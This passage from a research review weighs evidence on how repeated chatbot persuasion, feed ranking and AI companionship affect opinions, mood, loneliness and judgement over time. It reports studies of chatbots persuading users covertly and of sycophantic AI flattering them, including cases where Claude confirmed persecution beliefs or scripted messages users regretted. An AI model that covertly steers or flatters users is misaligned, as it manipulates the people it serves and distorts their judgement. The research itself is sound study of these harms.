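A later measurement comes from different experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people in trying to change strangers' minds about UK policy. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, they surveyed 2,782 of those strangers. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

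Neither constant fading nor a permanent residue fits this. Constant fading at the one-month rate would leave about 1% of the effect after five months and almost none after ten, whereas a permanent residue would leave 36% to 42%. The confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect, 0.4 to 3.3 points, is 3% to 26% of the original effect, which also falls between the two predictions. The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two papers used different models and issues.

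Suppose part of a conversation's persuasive effect disappears within a month and the rest fades at a steady rate, with 36% to 42% of the initial effect left after one month and 14% after ten. After the first month, the effect shrinks by about a tenth each month. If the effects of monthly conversations add up, their total would level off at roughly 4.6 times the initial effect of a single conversation, measured just after each one.

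| Assumption about fading | Total after 12 monthly doses | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| 36% to 42% survives each month | 1.6 to 1.7 doses | 1.6 to 1.7 doses |
| Fast fading, then about a tenth a month | 3.5 to 3.7 doses | about 4.6 doses |
| 36% to 42% never fades | 5.0 to 5.6 doses | none, until opinion can move no further |
| Toxin with an assumed seven-year half-life | 11.5 doses | about 122 doses |

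On this estimate, persuasion accumulates, though far less than a persistent toxin. The limit of 4.6 is probably too high, because the calculation gives the twelfth conversation as much effect as the first. By the twelfth, the person has heard most of the arguments and may also have heard the other side from friends, newspapers or another chatbot.

Few studies measure the effects of persuasion at several dates. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preliminary test that did. The researchers paid 4,423 people to do tasks on their own chatbot platform, one of which was to discuss social media. For half of them, the chatbot secretly argued that social media is good for mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations (SD), a unit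 based on how widely people's answers vary. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for the next several weeks. After nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

That also looks like quick fading followed by slower fading, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the true curve could be quite different. The effect lasted longest on one question, where people who had used the one-sided chatbot remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. That difference fell by more than half in the first three weeks, but then held at about 0.1 SD for another five. A change in what people believe experts think may last after the change in their general attitude has faded.

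Some effects outside politics show little fading over two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, an AI dialogue made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was the same size 14 days later, though the margin of error is wide enough that about half of it could have faded. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot persuaded people to make harsher moral judgements, and they were just as harsh two weeks later, but only a few dozen took part. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a chatbot's push towards rule-based morality had partly worn off after two weeks, while its push towards judging acts by their consequences had not detectably faded. Two weeks is too short to tell whether an effect that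 seems stable is fading slowly or not at all.

To measure accumulation directly, researchers would have to vary how many conversations people have. They could randomly assign people to have zero, one, four or twelve conversations on the same issue, and survey everyone one, three, six and twelve months after the last. The differences between the groups would show whether later conversations add as much as the first, and the repeated surveys would show how the combined effect fades. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most existing studies use one-off situations such as rating a single message.

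*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta et al., 2026) comes closer, with a public dataset of 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants reported how far their opinion had changed. But everyone in the final dataset completed all four conversations, so there is no group who stopped after one to compare them with. The dataset also excludes people who dropped out, who may have been the least persuaded.

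### How much personalisation adds

The size of each conversation's effect matters as well as how long it lasts. In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring increased this effect only slightly, though critics of personalised persuasion often assume it does so greatly. They gave models each participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also trained models on age, gender, party and other personal details. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the effect of an untailored conversation, and no tailoring method added more than one point. Instructing a model to use many facts added 2.3 points more than simply asking it to be persuasive.

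Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger gain. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, and gave some of the opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's view were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person who didn't have it.

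Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison. The 81.2% figure compares a personalised machine with a human, so it combines the effect of tailoring with any other advantage GPT-4 had. The original paper also reported that personalised GPT-4 did significantly better than ordinary GPT-4, but this rested on a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the odds were 48.7% higher with personal information, with a confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. That range includes both a small gain like the one in the *Science* paper and a large one, and the experiment had too few people in each condition to tell them apart.

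Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, which left little room for the long lists of facts that persuaded people in the *Science* experiments. Choosing the right argument for a particular person may matter more when there is space for only one, though neither paper tested that explanation.

Other results are also mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, matching messages to people's psychological profiles had a significant effect in 20 of 33 tests. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals, and personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one. In both studies, messages tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones, so personalising a message inaccurately can make it less persuasive.

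These experiments test whether a tailored argument persuades better than an untailored one, but not the more common kind of personalisation, in which a feed chooses what a person sees or a chatbot becomes familiar enough that they return every day. Either could expose a person to more persuasive messages without making any single message more persuasive.

### How large the doses are in ordinary use

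It is generous to assume that people would have a nine-minute political conversation with a chatbot every month, since researchers paid participants to have these conversations in most of the experiments. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota an assistant for planning trips, checking facts and similar tasks. After four weeks, they changed its instructions for some users. For the next eight weeks, whenever a conversation touched on jobs, money or automation, the assistant could add a sentence or two against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

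Those eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 SD. On a simple count of supporters and opponents of a $1,500 monthly payment, the open conversation shifted 21 people in every hundred. The hidden persuasion shifted about one in every hundred, which is too few to distinguish from none.

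The hidden dose was small mostly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. Even then, 40% never saw a mention of it, and the average user had only about 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The researchers cite a finding by Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

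In weekly surveys, the effect did not grow over the eight weeks. Users whose earlier conversations offered many openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but were no more persuaded. Timing seems to have mattered more. The effect was 0.10 SD among people who had a conversation that offered an opening in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had one in the preceding week. An effect that fades would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, and people who discuss money every day may differ in other ways.

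The experiment provides little evidence about accumulation over years, because an average of 1.2 conversations involves almost no repetition. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey participants again four weeks later to see whether the effects lasted, but cancelled the survey because the hidden effect was so small. They also found that users with the persuasive assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. This puts a practical limit on stronger persuasion, because a company that pushed harder would risk losing users.

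Basic income may also be an unrepresentative subject because most people rarely discuss it. They talk to chatbots far more readily about work, health and relationships, so a consistent slant in a chatbot's advice on those subjects would reach them much more often. The next section covers trials of how such use affects mood and loneliness.

### The experiment on X's feed

A feed can show users political content every time they open the app, even if they never raise the topic. The best evidence that this changes opinions comes from an experiment Gauthier and colleagues ran on X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned active American users to the For You feed or the chronological Following feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

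Some of these people had used the chronological feed before the experiment. Switching the algorithm on made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions about policy and current news moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction.

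Switching off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. That group was about three times as large, so a shortage of participants does not explain the result.

The researchers' explanation begins with the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow these activists. At the end, 11.7% of users who had the algorithm switched on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who return to a chronological feed keep seeing posts from these accounts, because that feed consists of posts from the accounts they follow.

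Gauthier and colleagues checked this by comparing participants' chronological feeds, including those of people who were using the algorithmic feed. The algorithm does not select the posts in a chronological feed, so any difference had to come from the accounts people followed. The share of posts by conservative accounts was nine percentage points, or 60%, higher in the group with the algorithm switched on. The sample was small because the data came only from people who installed a browser extension.

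The same mechanism could explain why an older experiment detected no change in political attitudes or polarisation. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw a different mix of political posts and spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. The experiment on X suggests that switching an algorithm off is a poor test of its political effect, because users keep the accounts it led them to. In a still earlier experiment, leaving Facebook altogether did reduce political polarisation, which fits this explanation because people who leave no longer see the accounts they followed. However, the Meta results are equally compatible with the algorithms having had no political effect to begin with, and many readers took them as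 evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect.

The evidence from X also has limits. Only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed, of whom 626 stayed on it and 580 switched. They had deliberately turned off X's default, and were somewhat older and better educated than other users. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who want control over their feed may also react differently to losing it. Partisanship, hostility towards the other party and wellbeing did not change. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

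No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The researchers infer that the effect persists by comparing two different groups of users, but slow fading could produce the same asymmetry even if followed accounts played no part. If opinions formed over years on the algorithmic feed fade like those in the middle row of estimates above, at about a tenth a month after the initial drop, seven weeks without the algorithm would remove only about a quarter of the effect, which would be hard to detect.

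### Where an effect can be stored

Dioxin accumulates in body fat. If the effects of persuasion also accumulate, one place they might do so is in a person's beliefs. The experiments on fading suggest that these changes in belief weaken over time, so maintaining them would take regular persuasion.

Repeated persuasion might have a lasting effect on people's habits even if no particular opinion lasts. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed the truth of claims with an AI over a month. The share of their conversation spent agreeing with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. If people grow used to agreeing, later messages may have more effect than earlier ones, and the formula, which assumes equal doses, would underestimate the total effect. But the AI may have been right more often than they were, in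 which case agreeing with it was sensible.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice over five days. One version of the chatbot drew on earlier sessions, another used answers from a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed over the week mainly because they kept using it, and less because of personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Everyone used some version of the chatbot, so the study cannot show how attitudes would have changed without a chatbot.

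The version with a memory also shows how information about a person can be stored outside them. After each day, the researchers' software summarised what the user had disclosed and gave the summary to the chatbot for the next session. The user might forget a remark about a difficult marriage, but the chatbot would still take it into account. A recommender that stores past clicks can likewise keep selecting alarming videos for someone who watched many of them during one bad winter. A company could measure how long old clicks affect recommendations by erasing the history of a random group of users and comparing what they see afterwards with what other users see.

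A follow list is also outside the person, but it is more than a residue because the accounts on it keep publishing. Someone who turns off the algorithm but keeps the list is still exposed to them. Unlike dioxin, though, the list can be cleared in a few minutes. Researchers could use this to separate the two explanations of the result on X. They could switch off the algorithm for a group of users and, for half of them, also restore the list of accounts they followed before they first used the algorithm. If only that half drifted back towards their earlier opinions, the list was sustaining the effect. If neither half did, the effect more likely persisted because their beliefs had changed.

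## Psychological effects of feeds and chatbots over time

Feeds and chatbots can make people miserable or lonelier without persuading them of anything. Researchers have looked for five kinds of psychological harm, and the evidence differs for each. Distress means low mood and anxiety. Compulsive use is use that continues although the person wants to cut down. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking company, however much company a person has. Dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or companionship. Loss of judgement means becoming too sure of being right, or handing over decisions one would rather have made oneself.

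### Mood after leaving Facebook or Instagram

In the largest experiment on distress, researchers paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of these users $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to deactivate for the first week only. Because both groups took a break, each had about as much reason as the other to give the answers it thought the researchers wanted.

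After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks. On an index combining these answers, people who had left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better than those who had left for one. The difference for Instagram was 0.041 SD, which did not meet the researchers' significance threshold after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Allcott and colleagues compare these figures with the average psychological intervention, which improves emotional state by 0.27 SD, more than four times the Facebook effect. A different index of young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022.

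Phone tracking data showed that participants spent most of the time freed up from Facebook, and all of the time freed up from Instagram, on other apps. The experiment therefore compares using one platform with using other phone apps. If those apps affect mood in a similar way, the experiment understates the effect of using all of them.

The experiment also measures the effect of the whole platform, because people who deactivated lost their friends' photographs, their groups and the comments under their own posts as well as the ranked feed. Allcott and colleagues cite Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that Facebook worsened students' mental health when it arrived at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. The site had no news feed then, so ranking cannot have been the cause.

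The experiment on X described earlier does isolate the effect of ranking, because everybody stayed on the platform. It found no change in wellbeing, although with fewer than 5,000 participants it could easily have missed an effect of 0.06 SD. The evidence that social media slightly lowers adults' mood is therefore stronger than the evidence that engagement optimisation does.

### Adolescents and the direction of cause

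Much of the public argument is about children, but Meta did not invite them to take part in the deactivation experiment. The evidence on children comes mainly from cohort studies, which follow the same children for years without assigning any of them to use social media more or less.

Two large cohort studies reached different results. Nagata and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, analysed surveys of 11,876 American children over three years, starting at the age of nine or ten. When children used social media more than was usual for them, they tended to report more depressive symptoms a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Comparing children with themselves rules out explanations that stay the same from year to year, such as a parent's education, but not those that change, such as a move to a rougher school. Researchers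 at the University of Manchester, writing in the *Journal of Public Health* (2026), followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression later.

Some results suggest a benefit. *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem* (Hales) reports a three-year study of 653 teenagers in which early social media use was associated with higher self-esteem among girls, and was not associated with less time spent with friends.

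Part of the disagreement probably comes from measuring use in hours. An hour of messages to a cousin counts the same as an hour of dieting videos, and teenagers are bad at estimating how long they spend on either. Allcott and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. They applied the usual non-experimental methods to data from their own experiment, and the results were wrong in directions they could not have predicted. This problem affects both the reassuring and the alarming cohort studies.

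Sceptics also point out that unhappy teenagers may scroll because they are unhappy. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Six in ten said they often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Other parts of young people's lives may also matter more than scrolling. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) describes international research that links their wellbeing more strongly to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits, although it also lists short-video scrolling as a concern.

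Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, should provide a better test than experiments on individuals, because whole groups of friends would leave together and nobody would be the only one missing the group chat. But the online safety regulator found more than eight in ten teenagers still using social media three months later, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). The share of children with accounts had fallen from 52% to 42%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). A smaller study of 408 adolescents, described in Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), found that daily use had held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and dipped slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. Many had got round the age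 checks with fake accounts or somebody else's.

Suppose that leaving social media improves a teenager's mood by 0.06 SD, as leaving Facebook did for adults, and that one teenager in ten leaves because of the ban. The average for all teenagers would then rise by 0.006 SD, which a survey of a few thousand people could not detect. If an early evaluation found no change in wellbeing, that result would mostly reflect how few teenagers the age checks had removed, and would be weak evidence about the effects of social media. The regulator is following the ban's outcomes for two years.

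### Compulsive use and the word "addiction"

People can use an app more than they want to without becoming depressed, so compulsive use needs its own evidence. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with American smartphone users. People who were paid to use social media less for a few weeks still used it less after the payments stopped. This is consistent with habit formation, in which using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. People who were given a way to limit their future screen time set limits and used their phones substantially less, so they had evidently been using them more than they wished. *Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

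Unlike most of the opinions in the last section, this kind of habit accumulates, because each day's use helps produce the next day's. It also weakens when people use social media less. The experiment covered social media as a whole, so it does not show how much of the habit comes from ranking and how much from wanting to know whether anybody has replied.

Whether to call this addiction is disputed. Clinicians normally reserve the word for people who cannot stop an activity even though it seriously harms them. In *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly*, Anderson and Wood (2025) found that 18% of the Instagram users surveyed thought themselves at least somewhat addicted, while only about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. They argue that most frequent users simply have strong habits, and that calling these habits addictions makes people feel less able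 to change them.

*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories* (Xiao et al., 2025) studied 4,285 children from the same American cohort that Nagata and colleagues used. Children whose use became increasingly compulsive had roughly two to three times the risk of later suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while total screen time did not predict that risk. The study cannot rule out that compulsive use is a symptom of some other problem, but it suggests that researchers who count hours may be measuring the wrong thing.

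### What a small average can hide

An average improvement of 0.060 SD could mean that everyone who left Facebook felt very slightly better, or that one person in twenty felt better by 1.2 SD, a very large change, and the rest felt no different.

Allcott and colleagues found hints of such differences. The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women aged 18 to 24. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and if a sample is divided in enough ways, some group will stand out by chance. Still, the Instagram result fits what the platform's critics have long said and Firullo's account of a feed that harms people who already have an eating disorder.

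One weakness of the argument is that a small average effect is equally compatible with large benefits to a few people, or with benefits and harms that nearly cancel out. More surveys of average mood won't separate these possibilities. Researchers could compare how many people in each group felt depressed "all of the time", since a large harm to a few would show up there first. Or they could run the experiment only with people whom a clinician considers vulnerable, which would need far fewer participants but raises harder ethical questions.

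### Loneliness and everyday use of chatbots

In the Gallup survey, 33% of young people had used AI as a companion, and those who treated it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gault reports that the researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else accounts for both. For example, a teenager with no adult to confide in might well be lonely and talk to a chatbot, but would be just as lonely without it. A survey taken only once cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

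Chatbots often help in short experiments. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes trials in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion ended with better wellbeing than those without it. But in another trial, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person, though someone with nobody to text may reasonably prefer a chatbot to nothing.

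People who use chatbots for longer seem to fare worse, but the best-known trial cannot show that the chatbot is responsible, because it did not randomise how long people talked. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they had started.

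But the participants chose how long to talk, so this comparison has the same defect as the Gallup survey. The features that Fang and colleagues did assign at random made very little difference. The gaps in average loneliness between types of chatbot and topic were all below 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 4. Across the whole sample, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the month, but no group went without a chatbot, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both declines.

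Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a trial of 625 American ChatGPT users modelled on the Facebook experiment. They paid 306 participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day, with a browser extension that blocked the common services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. That group also saw more people in person, and the gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. Their emotional state did not measurably change, which is a reason to treat loneliness and distress as separate outcomes.

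Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking their family for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Nobody would call it harm to ask a chatbot one such trivial question. But if chatbot use replaces these small exchanges, a person can lose a good deal of company without ever deciding to see less of anyone. That is closer to Nixon's incremental harm than a dramatic attachment to an AI companion would be. The written answers only partly support this explanation, since 8% of them mentioned turning to people in place of AI and 42% reported little or no change in social life.

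The trial also had uneven dropout, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, that alone would make giving up AI look beneficial. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured.

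AI companions may be different. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with an AI predicts lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. This is weaker evidence than an experimental result, but it points to the same mechanism, and AI companions may displace human contact more easily because they offer company themselves.

### Dependence on a chatbot

Researchers can vary a chatbot's manner to test directly whether it can make people dependent. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model, from very cold to very warm, using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to strengthen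 or weaken one trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, talk of feelings and the model's claims to have had experiences of its own.

The trial's distinction between liking something and wanting it comes from addiction research. People usually want what they like, but a person who becomes dependent on something can want it more while enjoying it less.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. People who talked to warm versions also felt less understood by the AI over time, yet they became more attached to it. They were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a difference that grew over the month, and at the end they were nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

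Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by these trends, and 23% fitted a profile of wanting the AI more while liking it less. They calculate that one more person will fit this profile for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discuss emotional matters. The profile only describes the direction of someone's ratings over four weeks and is not a diagnosis. Sadness also rose most in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, and people may feel similar sadness when an evening class ends.

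Four weeks of using a warm version of the AI made no detectable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, and the researchers suggest that they had missed a benefit rather than been harmed. The trial therefore found growing attachment to something that did people no measurable good. This attachment becomes harmful if AI use crowds out something better, and the experiment by Zhao and colleagues is some evidence that it can.

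Repetition seems to matter, but differences in when people were asked make the evidence less clear. Among another 1,506 people who had a single conversation, the warmth of the model made no difference a month later to their interest in AI companionship. The effect might need repeated conversations to build up. However, these people answered a month after their conversation, whereas the daily users answered at the end of their four weeks of use. One conversation might have had an effect that faded within the month, like the effects of political persuasion. A third group, who talked daily for a month and then waited another month before answering, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

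Half the design tested a form of personalisation by varying whether the AI could remember earlier conversations. People noticed the memory at once, but it had little effect on attachment and none on wellbeing. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that feelings of closeness depended more on continued use than on personalisation. Attachment came instead from a warm manner that was the same for everybody. Moderate warmth was most effective, since the warmest version put people off, and Kirk and colleagues place the typical model released in 2025 a little over halfway towards the most effective level.

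The trial also supports the earlier argument about training on approval. People liked a warm model less after a month than their first-session ratings suggested, and developers typically collect ratings from single conversations.

### Flattery and judgement

In experiments, sycophancy has had large effects on people's judgement immediately after a conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the selected posts, all of which other users had judged to show the poster in the wrong.

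They then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI set up either to affirm the user or not to. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and again finds an effect from a single conversation.

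A one-point change on a seven-point scale is large for eight exchanges with a chatbot. But the researchers only asked people what they intended to do immediately afterwards, and didn't check whether they later apologised. The quarrels were real and only one party described each of them, so nobody can know whether that person was wrong to believe they were in the right.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People with the agreeable AI ended less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 SD), although they spent just as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the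 people around them, and the narrower gap between the two statistically accounted for much of their lower satisfaction. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to a friend.

In this trial, three weeks of agreement did not measurably change participants' intellectual humility or make them more likely to think themselves better than average. It seems that a flattering conversation can persuade someone that they were right about one quarrel without making them more arrogant. The trial did find harm to how participants experienced other people, which the earlier experiments had not looked for.

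*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined how often people in a three-week sycophancy study used an AI to interpret or judge their lives for them. This became significantly more common with the sycophantic version but not with the balanced one. That contrast does not show that flattery gradually teaches people to defer, because the balanced version showed a weaker upward trend too, and a direct test found no significant difference between the trends (p = 0.99).

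All these experiments assigned people to a chatbot and usually to a topic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude in which people chose both. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values, which they call disempowerment. In some conversations the AI confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others it wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions about when to send them, and users appeared to send them as written. A few users came back and expressed regret, one of them saying "it wasn't me".

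Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But a rate per conversation doesn't show how cases were distributed among users. If each user has a thousand conversations a year, a rate of one in a thousand could mean one bad conversation for every user, or a hundred for one user in a hundred. Only the second would resemble a cumulative injury. The analysis treated each conversation separately to protect privacy, so it could not distinguish between these patterns. In most cases it also measured only the potential for harm, since transcripts seldom record what the user did next.

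Among conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and different people may have started leaving feedback. Users also gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than other conversations, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found in the laboratory.

Sharma and colleagues make a plausible but so far untested argument that such episodes compound. Someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in a situation shaped by it, and makes their next decision from there. They compare this with people who "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship. This is the mechanism in the literature closest to slow violence as Nixon describes it, because a person's changed circumstances would keep harming them after they had forgotten the conversation. Someone who leaves a job or a marriage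 on a chatbot's advice cannot undo that as easily as they could clear a follow list.

### Weeks of evidence and years of harm

Nixon's cases run for decades. The trials are much shorter.

| Trial | What differed between groups | Length | Main final measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Time away from Facebook or Instagram | 6 weeks | Within two weeks of the end |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time away from AI assistants | 2 weeks | At the end |
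| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | 4 weeks | At the end |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | 4 weeks | At the end |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Whether the AI agreed | 3 weeks | At the end |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether the AI agreed | 1 conversation | Straight afterwards |

The two experiments on leaving can detect only harm that a few weeks' absence undoes. If residents of Bien Hoa had been moved to Hanoi for six weeks, their health would have improved very little, because the dioxin was already in their bodies. That result would not have shown that the spraying was harmless. Similarly, if ten years of feeds had left a person with a shorter attention span or fewer friends, a six-week break would not restore either. The small effect that Allcott and colleagues measured is the reversible part of the harm, and nobody knows whether there is also a lasting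 part.

Zhao and colleagues still found a difference in loneliness, of 0.16 SD, two weeks after participants were free to use AI again. By then, the two-week group also reported more competence and autonomy than the others, which it had not done at the end of its two weeks without AI. These benefits of stopping lasted or appeared late, which suggests that the effects of use might too. Participants said they were still using AI less, but the smaller number who shared their ChatGPT records showed no clear difference, so continued abstention may or may not be the reason.

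The same trial found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but no relation to how many minutes a day they used it. Harm that built up over the years could explain this pattern, but so could differences in character between people who signed up early and those who signed up late. The experiment could not separate these explanations because it could not randomly assign when people opened their accounts.

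There is some evidence that effects accumulate gradually within a month, mostly for attachment and habit. Other effects came early and stayed level. The people whom Ibrahim and colleagues assigned to an agreeable AI were already more willing to seek its advice near the start, and the shift persisted without clearly growing. There is almost no evidence for or against delayed effects. The cohort studies of adolescents cover several years, but they look for effects from one year to the next, and they cannot show how a twelve-year-old's feed affects the same person at thirty.

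A proper test would assign people to different versions of a feed or chatbot and keep measuring them for years, including after everyone had returned to the same version. It would have to start soon because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, experiments that introduce AI to new users become harder to run as fewer people remain who do not use it. They add that the main alternative, paying existing users to stop, cannot show what those users were like before they began.

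## Who can see the harm and who bears it

The companies that run feeds and chatbots could most easily run a trial lasting years. Users see only their own screens, and academics and regulators mostly see what the companies release. Nixon's phrase "out of sight" does not distinguish between these groups. Thom Davies raised a similar objection to the phrase after fieldwork among people who could see and smell the pollution around them.

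### What the residents of Freetown notice

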